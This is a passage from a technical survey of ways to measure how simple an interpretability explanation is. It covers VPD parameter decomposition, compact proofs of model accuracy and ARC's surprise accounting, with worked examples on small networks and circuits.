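1. Storing a subcomponent's numbers with b bits of precision causes an error of size δ ≈ a₁2⁻ᵇ.
2. The error does no harm on tokens where the subcomponent is unimportant. On every other token it raises the KL divergence by about a₂δⁿ, for some whole number n.
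3. If the subcomponent matters on s tokens, the total harm is s × a₂δⁿ, and this has to stay below a limit ε.

Solving for b gives

b > (1/n) log₂ s + constant,

where the constant is the same for all subcomponents. If harm grows with the square of the error (n = 2), a subcomponent that matters four times as often needs one more bit of precision. Multiplying the precision by the number of uses gives a cost that grows like s log₂ s, and the frequency-minimality loss follows this form:

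Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c), summed over subcomponents and divided by the number of tokens.

During training, s_c is the sum of a subcomponent's importances, each raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4. For the pair of circuits, the sum is 9,967 if they share a subcomponent and 8,969 if each has its own, so separating them now lowers the sum.

The argument assumes that the same error does equal harm in every subcomponent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also depends on how often the sender transmits each subcomponent's numbers. Multiplying by s makes sense if the sender transmits them again each time the network uses the subcomponent. If the sender instead transmits a dictionary once, as in the SAE code, each subcomponent takes b bits per number only once, and splitting one in two makes the message longer. The authors say they arrived at the loss mostly by trial and error, and its effect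 in experiments is a better reason to accept it than the derivation.

### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism may need several operations in different layers, so the last step is to group subcomponents into full parameter components. Here the mechanistic description length returns almost unchanged. For k groups, Bushnaq and colleagues minimise

L = Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i),

where s_i is the number of tokens on which at least one member of group i matters, and r_i is the number of subcomponents in the group.

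They justify the two terms with two receivers. The first wants explanations for a whole dataset, so it gets the dictionary of groups once and then needs only log₂ k bits to look up each group in use. The second wants to understand a single input and has no dictionary, so the sender has to transmit the weights of every group in use, and the number of bits grows with r_i. The first term matters because reusing the same groups makes it easier to unify explanations of different inputs. The second matters because a person has to inspect all of those weights. α sets the relative importance of the two terms.

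Merging two subcomponents saves an index when both matter but wastes weights when only one does. If they matter equally often, and each matters a fraction p of the time that the other does, merging lowers L when

α < p / (1 − p) × ½ log₂ k.

With 10,000 groups, subcomponents that coincide half the time merge only if α is below 6.6, while those that coincide 90% of the time merge if α is below 60. An actual count of bits would make α much larger. Even the smaller subcomponents in the language model contain 1,536 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 8 bits each. With α that large, two of them should merge only if they coincide more than 99.9% of the time. The choice of α therefore depends on how coarse an explanation the researcher wants, and two networks' totals are comparable only if both use the same α.

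The authors did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found that most subcomponents made sense on their own. Their procedure is also limited to subcomponents that matter at the same token, so it can miss a circuit in which one part acts on an early token and another on a later one.

L leaves out the dictionary itself, on the grounds that it only has to be described once. As a result, L can be small even for a network that memorises. The alarm network that stores 256 patterns separately would need one component per pattern, but naming the one in use takes only 8 bits. The network that adds for switch 3 and subtracts for switch 7 needs just two components, but L doesn't count this difference in dictionary size.

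### Results on a small language model

VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices, and it used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them matter at each token. Many respond to something recognisable. In the second layer, for instance, one subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and another to the word "it", and together they detect phrases like "it is". Another pair makes the model attend to the previous token, and its effect spans several attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time.

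VPD reduces how much a person has to inspect, since the 205 subcomponents contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, while the matrices contain 28 million weights. Listing the subcomponents' indices takes 205 × 13.3, or about 2,700, bits per token, far more than sending the text. The dictionary of 10,000 subcomponents contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, which makes it about as large as the part of the network it describes, so VPD does not compress the network as a whole.

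The list also loses some accuracy. The original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 per token. The loss is 2.72 with all subcomponents present and only the remainder missing, but 2.94 with only the listed subcomponents, a difference of a third of a bit per token. The model had already reached that level after 12% of its training, so the short list is missing most of what the model learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the figure was similar, 10%, for an SAE on a single layer of GPT-4, although VPD replaced every layer.

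VPD was compared with two kinds of transcoder, with all four of the model's MLP layers (which process each token separately) replaced at once. Per-layer transcoders imitate one layer each, while the features of cross-layer transcoders can write to several layers. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD had the lowest loss for a given sparsity. This was true whether sparsity was measured by the number of active parts per matrix, the number per layer, or the total number of parameters in the active parts. The last measure is the closest to a description length.

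But VPD's standard objective gives it an advantage, because it rewards accurate predictions, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce activations. Training the transcoders on predictions too removed VPD's clear lead. One set of per-layer transcoders added 0.23 to the loss, while VPD added 0.42. These transcoders had trained on inputs from the original model, though. When each one instead received the slightly wrong output of the one before it, transcoders trained this way added about 3 to the loss. VPD added between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test. That consistency is better evidence of faithfulness than a low loss under a single condition, since a transcoder can reach a low loss by compensating for errors that the original network never makes.

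They also tested feature splitting. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used almost all of the extra entries. When they gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above), and neither sparsity nor accuracy changed much. Anthropic's researchers had hoped to find this kind of stopping point in activations.

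A second test is less convincing. It measures how often a feature in a small dictionary resembles more than one feature in a large dictionary. This happened for 57% of per-layer transcoder features and only 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. But VPD's subcomponents seldom closely resemble those from another run at all. Between runs that differ only in their random starting point, the best match for a subcomponent's write direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.48 (1 would mean identical directions). The average is 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with their standard objective. VPD may be finding a stable number of parts without finding the same parts each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network can have many equally good decompositions. If so, the network could determine the length of the description without determining which parts are in it.

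### How much removal the list survives

The exclusion of lookup tables is only as good as the search for harmful masks. After training, the authors let a fresh adversary search for longer and longer:

| Steps of adversarial search | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score below 11. After 320 steps, the masked network scores much worse because it gives high probability to wrong tokens. Removing certain combinations of the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant ruins the output, so the short lists leave out something the computation depends on.

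Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition should not be expected to be completely robust. A network may hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the idle circuits then add a little noise that mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, which would change the output even if the decomposition were correct. To prevent this, they make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults. The figures in the table already include this restriction, with 128 texts in a batch, so noise specific to single inputs is unlikely to account for most of the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much higher robustness is possible, but they cannot say how much an explanation needs. They suggest that, in practice, a decomposition should withstand the removals that someone might realistically want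 to make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology.

VPD's developers call it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a forum post, *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The first outside test on larger models is discouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used VPD on one matrix from each of three models. They showed a language model five pieces of text, four of which activated the same subcomponent, and asked it to pick out the fifth. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2, 20% for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B.

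One reason, according to Cao and colleagues, is that a weight matrix can be divided in many ways and the weights alone do not show which division the network uses. Their own method ties each piece of a matrix to a feature of the activations, and it scored between 57% and 68%. However, it leaves out the losses that make VPD's pieces survive independent removal, so it has no direct protection against lookup tables. VPD also needs extensive tuning for each new model, and its developers designed it for whole networks, so the test can't separate a failure of the idea from a failure of the training. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) suggests reducing the compute needed for large models by decomposing only the mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of data.

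### Short lists and simple computations

Even a fully robust list would be only a proxy for the short description of the computation that Bushnaq and colleagues want. The subcomponents sum to the network's weights, but each neuron applies a nonlinear function to their combined result, so their effects on the output do not simply add. The list therefore fails the condition of independent additivity that Ayonrinde and colleagues set for activation codes. Someone who understands each of 205 subcomponents may still have to learn how they interact, and there are 20,910 pairs. Two lists of equal length can thus describe computations that are not equally hard to understand, and the difference can be large.

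The paper's diagrams of how subcomponents influence each other show how strongly one subcomponent affects another, but not by what function, and nobody could compute the model's output from them without the original model. An early analysis suggests that the interactions are simpler than they might have been. The paper speculates that this is because subcomponents with many complicated interactions would be hard to remove without damage, but calls the evidence far from definitive.

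Rank and frequency of use are their current proxies for simplicity. Rank has failed in one case, where two circuits share a single operation, and they expect there may be other failures they have not noticed. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is and regard finding one as an open problem.

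## The view that understanding shows in a short proof

The work it takes to check a network's computation is one measure of how simple that computation is, which a list of parameters doesn't show. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove this without trying every input. The length of the proof stands for the size of the explanation, and the gap between the guaranteed and true accuracy stands for the unexplained error.

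### From an explanation to a guarantee

The theorem always has the same form:

average score of the network over all inputs ≥ b.

The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a lower bound on accuracy. The proof uses a program, C, that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and an argument, Q, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, for any weights. Running C on a particular network gives b, and the record of the run completes the proof. Gross and colleagues expect this record to be far longer than Q, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

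Two programs give a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. The first immediately returns 0, which is uninformative. The second, brute force, runs the network on every possible input and returns its exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it leads to a program that is much shorter than brute force and still gives a bound well above zero.

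A stripped-down alarm network might work by adding up a total. It adds 4 if switch 3 is on, subtracts 4 if switch 7 is on, subtracts a constant 2, and adds a small weight for each of the other eight switches that is on. The alarm sounds if the total is above zero. Without the small weights, the total is 2 when switch 3 is on and switch 7 is off, and −2 or −6 otherwise. If each small weight is at most 0.2 in size, together they can shift the total by at most 1.6, which is too little to change whether the alarm sounds. Checking four cases and one short sum therefore proves that, for all 1,024 inputs, the alarm sounds exactly when switch 3 is on and switch 7 is off.

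Now suppose the eight small weights all have size 0.3, four of them positive and four negative. They can shift the total by at most 1.2, so the network is still always right. But a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a shift of 2.4. It can then guarantee the answer only for the quarter of inputs where the total would otherwise be −6, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to 25% although the network makes no mistakes. A proof that also used the signs would guarantee 100%, but it would be slightly longer.

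A proof must hold whatever the unexplained parts of the network do, so it has to allow for the worst case. Researchers often test an explanation by ablating the parts it leaves out, which means switching them off or replacing them with averages, and then checking whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a *pessimal* ablation, which sets those parts to the values that do the most damage. A proof has to cover every damaging combination, including those that no input produces, whereas VPD's adversary can miss some.

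### Finding the largest of four numbers

The first test used a very small transformer, with one attention head and no MLP layer. It takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and Gross and colleagues could not feasibly check every input by brute force for longer sequences. They trained 151 copies of the network from different random seeds, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and tried 102 proof strategies on each.

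At the last position, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from all four positions. In this network, it gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

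The table shows the average results for five of the strategies. Unexplained dimensions are the numbers that someone would still have to specify after accepting all the proof's assumptions about the network's structure.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
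| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff trick" | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |

The cubic proof relies mainly on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are 10 and 30. If the network is right when both of the others are 10 and when both are 30, it must also be right for the mixture, because the evidence for any wrong answer lies between its values in those two cases. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers, of which there are roughly 64³ ignoring order, and to assume the worst about their order. This makes the proof four million times shorter than brute force and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

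The sub-cubic proof also uses what the researchers learned about attention. Larger numbers get much more weight, so numbers well below the maximum have little effect. Instead of checking each one separately, the proof groups them and assumes the worst case for the whole group. If another number comes too close to the maximum, the proof counts the sequence as a mistake. The program therefore only has to go through pairs of numbers instead of triples.

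Copying shortens the proof because attending to the largest number is then enough to get the right answer. The program can therefore check a single table of each attended number's effect on each possible answer. But Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to check the copying without computing the whole table, and they attribute this partly to not knowing how the weights implement the copying.

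The "mean+diff trick" is a piece of algebra. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of a sum whose first term is −y and whose second is y plus a small remainder, where y lies between 0 and 10. The terms nearly cancel, so the true minimum is close to 0. Minimising them separately gives about −10, because it uses y = 10 in the first and y = 0 in the second. The trick avoids this by moving the predictable part of the second term into the first before minimising. It doubles the guaranteed accuracy without changing either of the other columns. Knowing where to apply it takes some knowledge of the network, but a weak bound can come from a clumsy proof as well as from poor understanding.

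### What the length leaves out

Counting operations removes the advantage of using the network itself as the decoder for its activations. A proof may still run the network, but running it on every input gives the longest proof in the table, so an explanation scores well only if it reduces the number of operations needed.

A drawback of this choice is that proof length mixes the size of a description with its running time. A brute-force program is a few lines long but takes 2⁴⁷ operations to run. A long list of separate facts could be quick to check and would count as short. The measure also leaves out Q, which contains the reasoning a person would have to follow, such as the argument about mixtures. It includes the work of checking an explanation but not of finding it. When a proof splits a matrix into simpler patterns, for instance, the researchers count only the operations needed to confirm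 that the split is valid.

Unexplained dimensionality is closer to a description length, though it counts numbers instead of bits. The brute-force proof leaves 2³⁰ numbers unexplained, one score for each of 64 answers on each of 2²⁴ inputs. The cubic proof leaves 12,800, which are the entries of five tables that describe attention, copying and a few minor effects. The network has only 8,320 weights, so the cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than there are weights, and the basic sub-cubic proof leaves about as many. Both proofs greatly compress the table of the network's behaviour without compressing the network.

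### Two correlations

Gross and colleagues report that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call this correlation suggestive and give no coefficient for it. Judging by the averages, it comes mostly from the large differences between brute force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs. The pattern is hard to see among the sub-cubic strategies. For example, simplifying attention halves the unexplained dimensions but doubles the operations (both figures are rounded to powers of two). Some correlation is also inevitable, because a program has to compute or look up whatever the explanation doesn't cover.

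They also found that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, that larger numbers get more weight. This pattern is on average 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between copies of the network, and a higher ratio means the simplification is more faithful. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio explains 41% of the variance in the bounds, but the effect is small. A copy with a ratio one standard deviation above average has a bound only about 2.6 percentage points higher. In versions of the task with longer sequences or more numbers, the ratio explains between 22% and 42% of the variance.

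Across all strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding give *worse* bounds because they simplify more and therefore lose more. Bounds can only be used to compare explanations whose proofs are of similar length.

The results on longer inputs are more impressive than either correlation. The number of possible inputs grows rapidly with sequence length, but the explanation stays the same. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88%.

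### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is roughly one strong pattern plus a small remainder with no visible structure. Multiplying them out shows that the remainder of the product is small too. A proof that skips this multiplication to save operations must allow for the worst case, in which the remainders reinforce each other as much as possible. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude above the real error, so the guarantee is worthless.

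In a deeper network this happens again at every layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general inequality,

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, δₗ is the error that the explanation adds at that layer, and Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01 at every layer, the limit is 0.15 after four layers and 41 after twelve. Real errors often point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, but a proof cannot rely on this without a reason.

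Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. If so, a long proof may show only that the network contains noise, not that researchers have missed a mechanism. They suggest that replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of what typically happens could avoid this problem.

### Addition and permutations

The network that finds the largest number has no MLP layer. MLP layers are harder to summarise because their neurons apply a nonlinear function. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP layer of a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described what the layer computes but confirmed it only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, so the sum over all neurons approximates an integral with a known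 value.

The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the curve. A single pass over the 512 neurons therefore bounds the error for every input. For the network's four main frequencies, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. The explanation does prove something, but the proof overstates the error by a factor of more than ten. The actual error is smaller because gaps between rectangles in some places partly cancel overlaps in others, and the researchers don't know of a way to account for this that takes little computation.

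Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Other researchers had already published two different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, in which the network represents each rearrangement by its effect on a small, symmetrical set of points. Their proof has three steps:

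1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and compute the margin by which the right answer beats the others. Because of the symmetry, one run covers all 14,400 inputs.
2. Bound the difference between the outputs of the idealised network and the real one.
3. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than this difference.

The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation. In the 55 networks without such departures, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

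One of the older explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. The researchers who proposed it had tested it by intervening on the network's internal states, and the results had not counted against it. But when Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the explanation could not possibly fit, the results did not count against it either. Trying to write a proof therefore revealed a gap that the interventions had missed.

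They still do not think the 0% refutes the older explanation, since that explanation describes part of the structure correctly and their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A tight bound strongly supports an explanation, but a loose one is only weak evidence against it. The same asymmetry applies to scoring a network by its shortest known proof, because someone may later find a shorter one.

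### Larger networks

In all of this work, people wrote the proofs by hand for one type of network and one task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which treats simplicity as one of several virtues of an explanation, describes scaling to much larger models as an open problem. It lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. Fine-tuning a network in this way could shrink the part that the explanation leaves out, but the guarantee would then apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

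*Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to remove the need for handwritten proofs. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The paper gives a recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, which in principle works for any network that has a crosscoder. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives meaningful bounds for a single MLP layer, but the bounds for the whole model are still too loose to guarantee anything.

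Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron. If one feature dominates each neuron, a proof can treat the features separately. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for 30% of the features' combined strength at a neuron. A penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In a middle layer, one penalised crosscoder kept 63% of its performance when only the dominant feature was left at each neuron, while an ordinary one kept 10%.

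Other recent work proves limits on an explanation's error without measuring the proof's length. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for small circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied how much SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 and other language models can differ from the layer they imitate when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms.

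Ladner and Althoff set a lower limit on this worst-case error by searching for harmful inputs, and an upper limit by proof. In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers, so the explanations do get worse there, and the result is not just a product of loose proofs. Training an SAE with the proof in mind lowered the upper limit by about 90% in one layer. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest when synonyms were substituted. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. The proof software cannot yet handle a whole language model, so they had to examine each layer separately, using a region built around observed activations instead of one derived from all possible substitutions.

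## The view that understanding is the removal of surprise

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst that its unexplained parts could do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to use a best guess instead. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because they often require proving that some structure is absent, which is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but anyone who knows of no pattern in the digits would guess a tenth.

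ARC calls an argument of this kind a heuristic explanation. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, and it gives the best estimate given everything pointed out so far. The estimate is not guaranteed to be correct, and a newly discovered pattern can overturn it. Interpretability researchers already reason like this informally. If a neuron that detects curves feeds a curve detector in a later layer, they conclude that it helps the later detector, without proving that no other neuron cancels its signal.

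For the alarm network whose eight small weights all have size 0.3, a proof that uses only those sizes guarantees an accuracy of 25%. A heuristic explanation with the same information treats the unknown signs as coin tosses. The small weights can change whether the alarm sounds only if at least seven of the eight switches are on and all of those push the total in the same harmful direction. The chance of this is 17 in 65,536, and a quarter of the inputs are safe in any case, so the estimated accuracy is 99.98%. The true accuracy is 100%. If all eight weights were positive, it would be 98.2%, and someone who noticed the pattern could correct the estimate.

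In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu applied the idea to the small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. His argument roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, his estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds.

### Why both terms are in bits

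To measure how good a heuristic explanation is, ARC asks how surprising the network's behaviour remains once one has the explanation, and adds the surprises in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of surprise, which is also its length in an ideal code. The first term measures the surprise of the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have turned out otherwise. A fact with an even chance of being false adds 1 bit. The second term measures the surprise of the network's behaviour, using the probabilities that the explanation assigns to it.

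The two terms correspond to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound. But a proof's length is measured in operations and its looseness in lost accuracy, and there is no fixed way to convert one into the other. Surprise accounting measures both terms in bits, so a new observation is worth including if it removes more bits than it adds. ARC compares the sum to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for statistical models that combines a penalty for each free parameter with a penalty for poor fit.

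Under this sum, a lookup table can explain a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. If the network generalises, an explanation that uses the general pattern may need fewer bits than the table.

### A circuit that is always true

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half combines the inputs through four gates, then two, then one. The bottom half has the same layout and uses the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the two results. Some of the wires also have NOT gates. The arrangement looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

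| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output might as well be a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise.

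The first observation is that the final gate is an OR. This adds 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each output now has a probability of 0.75 and a surprise of only 0.415 bits.

The second observation is about the NOT gates. Each wire that enters a gate in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate are also partners, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs that come directly from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. The two wires in each pair could have matched or differed, so the pattern adds 15 bits.

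The first gates in the two halves therefore receive opposite values. If a gate and its partner are of different types, their outputs are also opposite. If they are of the same type, the relation disappears on average. The explanation does not yet include the gates' types, so it assumes that half the pairs differ, and the correlation between the halves weakens from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 at the last gate. An OR gate gives FALSE only if both of its inputs are FALSE, which now has a probability of 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.219, so the probability of TRUE rises to 0.781. This removes 15.08 bits of surprise, barely more than the 15 bits that the pattern added.

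The last observation is that each AND gate in one half is paired with an OR gate in the other, which adds one bit for each of the seven pairs. By one of De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B). Applying this law throughout the circuit shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. One of the two must therefore be TRUE, so no surprise is left.

Without the pattern of NOT gates, the pattern of AND and OR gates would add 7 bits and remove no surprise, raising the total to 114.25 bits. A search that keeps only observations that lower the total would therefore have to find the pattern of NOT gates first, and that pattern lowers the total by only 0.08 bits. In 2024, ARC planned to find explanations of neural networks by using gradient descent to adjust the explanations' free parameters and minimise total surprise. Judging by this circuit, such a search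 could easily stall before reaching a good explanation.

### When to stop looking

The search can stop at 23 bits because Hilton built the circuit and knows how much structure it contains. Hilton chose the gates of the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. The circuit has 15 gates that could each be AND or OR, and 30 wires that could each have a NOT gate, which makes 45 two-way choices. The pattern in the explanation fixes 23 of them, so a random circuit has a 1 in 2²³ chance of following it. ARC's general rule is to compare the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

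The rule is a reason to stop, but 23 bits is not the minimum. Hilton selected for exact negation, which is more than the circuit needs to be always TRUE. Suppose two partner gates receive opposite inputs. If both are OR gates, at least one output is still TRUE, and the only combination that can fail is two ANDs. NOT gates further along can reverse the roles of AND and OR, but three of the four combinations always work. An explanation that requires only a working combination adds log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits per pair instead of 1, for a total of 18.9 bits.

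In this example, the final explanation is also a proof. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. If the circuit computed one, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random. Nobody would have a proof of that, but it would still be right to stop looking for a better explanation.

### What a bit of surprise measures

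Every bit count for the circuit depends on a reference class, the set of circuits it is assumed to come from. ARC's class makes AND and OR equally likely at each gate. If AND gates were nine times as common, noticing the final OR would add 3.3 bits instead of 1, and the full explanation would add about 36 instead of 23. Someone who often saw circuits joined to their own negations might count the whole pattern as 2 or 3 bits. Hilton concedes that the choice of class is arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to a formal definition. The choice of language in MDL poses the same difficulty, which matters most when the totals are as small as these.

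It is also unclear what the first term counts. ARC describes it both as the number of times an explanation happens to "work out" and as its number of free parameters, and these can differ. At least three readings are possible:

- If surprise is description length, the sender must also identify the pattern. Naming one gate out of 15 takes 3.9 bits, which the 1 bit for the final OR gate leaves out. Someone who tried a thousand patterns and reported the one that fitted should add another 10 bits for the choice.
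- If surprise is information gain, meaning the improbability of what one learns, the best explanation is a single check that the circuit is always TRUE. At least one circuit in 2¹⁸·⁹ passes this check, so it adds at most 18.9 bits and leaves none. But it only restates the fact to be explained.
- If surprise includes computation, running the circuit on all 256 inputs has to count for something. Otherwise, one can list all 45 choices, run the circuit, and have no surprise left. That total of 45 bits is less than half of what remains after a real insight about the final gate.

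ARC's stopping rule excludes the list of 45 choices, because the pattern has only 23 bits, but it allows the single check. The accounting therefore also needs a rule about which checks count as explanations. Hilton acknowledges that much of the accounting is still ambiguous or informal.

Ordinary MDL would not have produced any of these explanations. The data here are 256 outputs that are all TRUE, so the best model is a program that ignores its input and prints TRUE. This program describes the circuit's behaviour perfectly, which makes it behaviourally faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, but it doesn't explain why these particular gates produce that behaviour. In surprise accounting, we keep the circuit fixed and look for that explanation.

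The method also needs a known fact to start from, but nobody can run a large network on every input. Hilton suggests starting from something that sampling supports, such as "the output is TRUE at least 99% of the time". The best explanation of this weaker fact is probably still the pattern of all gates, which implies that the output is always TRUE.

### Full understanding of very small networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) turns the stopping rule into a definition. By this definition, researchers fully understand a network if they can estimate its accuracy from its weights with a total surprise no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. If training had to find the best of 2⁴⁰ equally likely networks, that would be 40 bits. The number of bits cannot exceed the storage size of the weights, but it may be far smaller.

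AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a small set of hidden values. These networks are trained to give the position of the second-largest number in the sequence.

The smallest case in ARC's study has two hidden values, 10 parameters and a sequence of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes about one mistake in 13,000. Because the network has no constant terms and its nonlinear function only replaces negative values with zero, the difference between its two output scores always has the form

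a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and change between six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the network is right whenever the appropriate coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, it is right for nearly all inputs only if the coefficients are almost equal. ARC's account has three parts:

1. The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights between hidden values is larger than 1 in size, add 14 bits.
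2. Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions adds 4 bits.
3. In each of the other two regions, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per region, or 22.

The total is about 40 bits. Rescaling the hidden values at the start adds nothing to it, because this works for any weights, and steps of pure deduction add nothing either. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation predicts an error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about one in 13,000, which matches the observed rate. ARC also used the analysis to write by hand a network with weights of 1 and −1 that never makes a mistake.

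ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, because training probably did have to make those coefficients nearly equal, but no one measured that amount. Hilton knew the number for the circuit from having built it. For a trained network, the only firm figure is an upper limit, which here is 320 bits at 32 bits per parameter. The 40-bit estimate and the judgement that it is low enough both rely on the same intuitions about what was likely by chance.

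ARC accepts this explanation, which checks the regions almost one by one, only because there are so few of them. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so in a much deeper network the checks would add more bits than the weights contain.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's parts to reduce the number of checks. It believes it "more-or-less" understands the network fully, though it is less sure than in the first case. The analysis again led to a better network, which is right 99.99% of the time.

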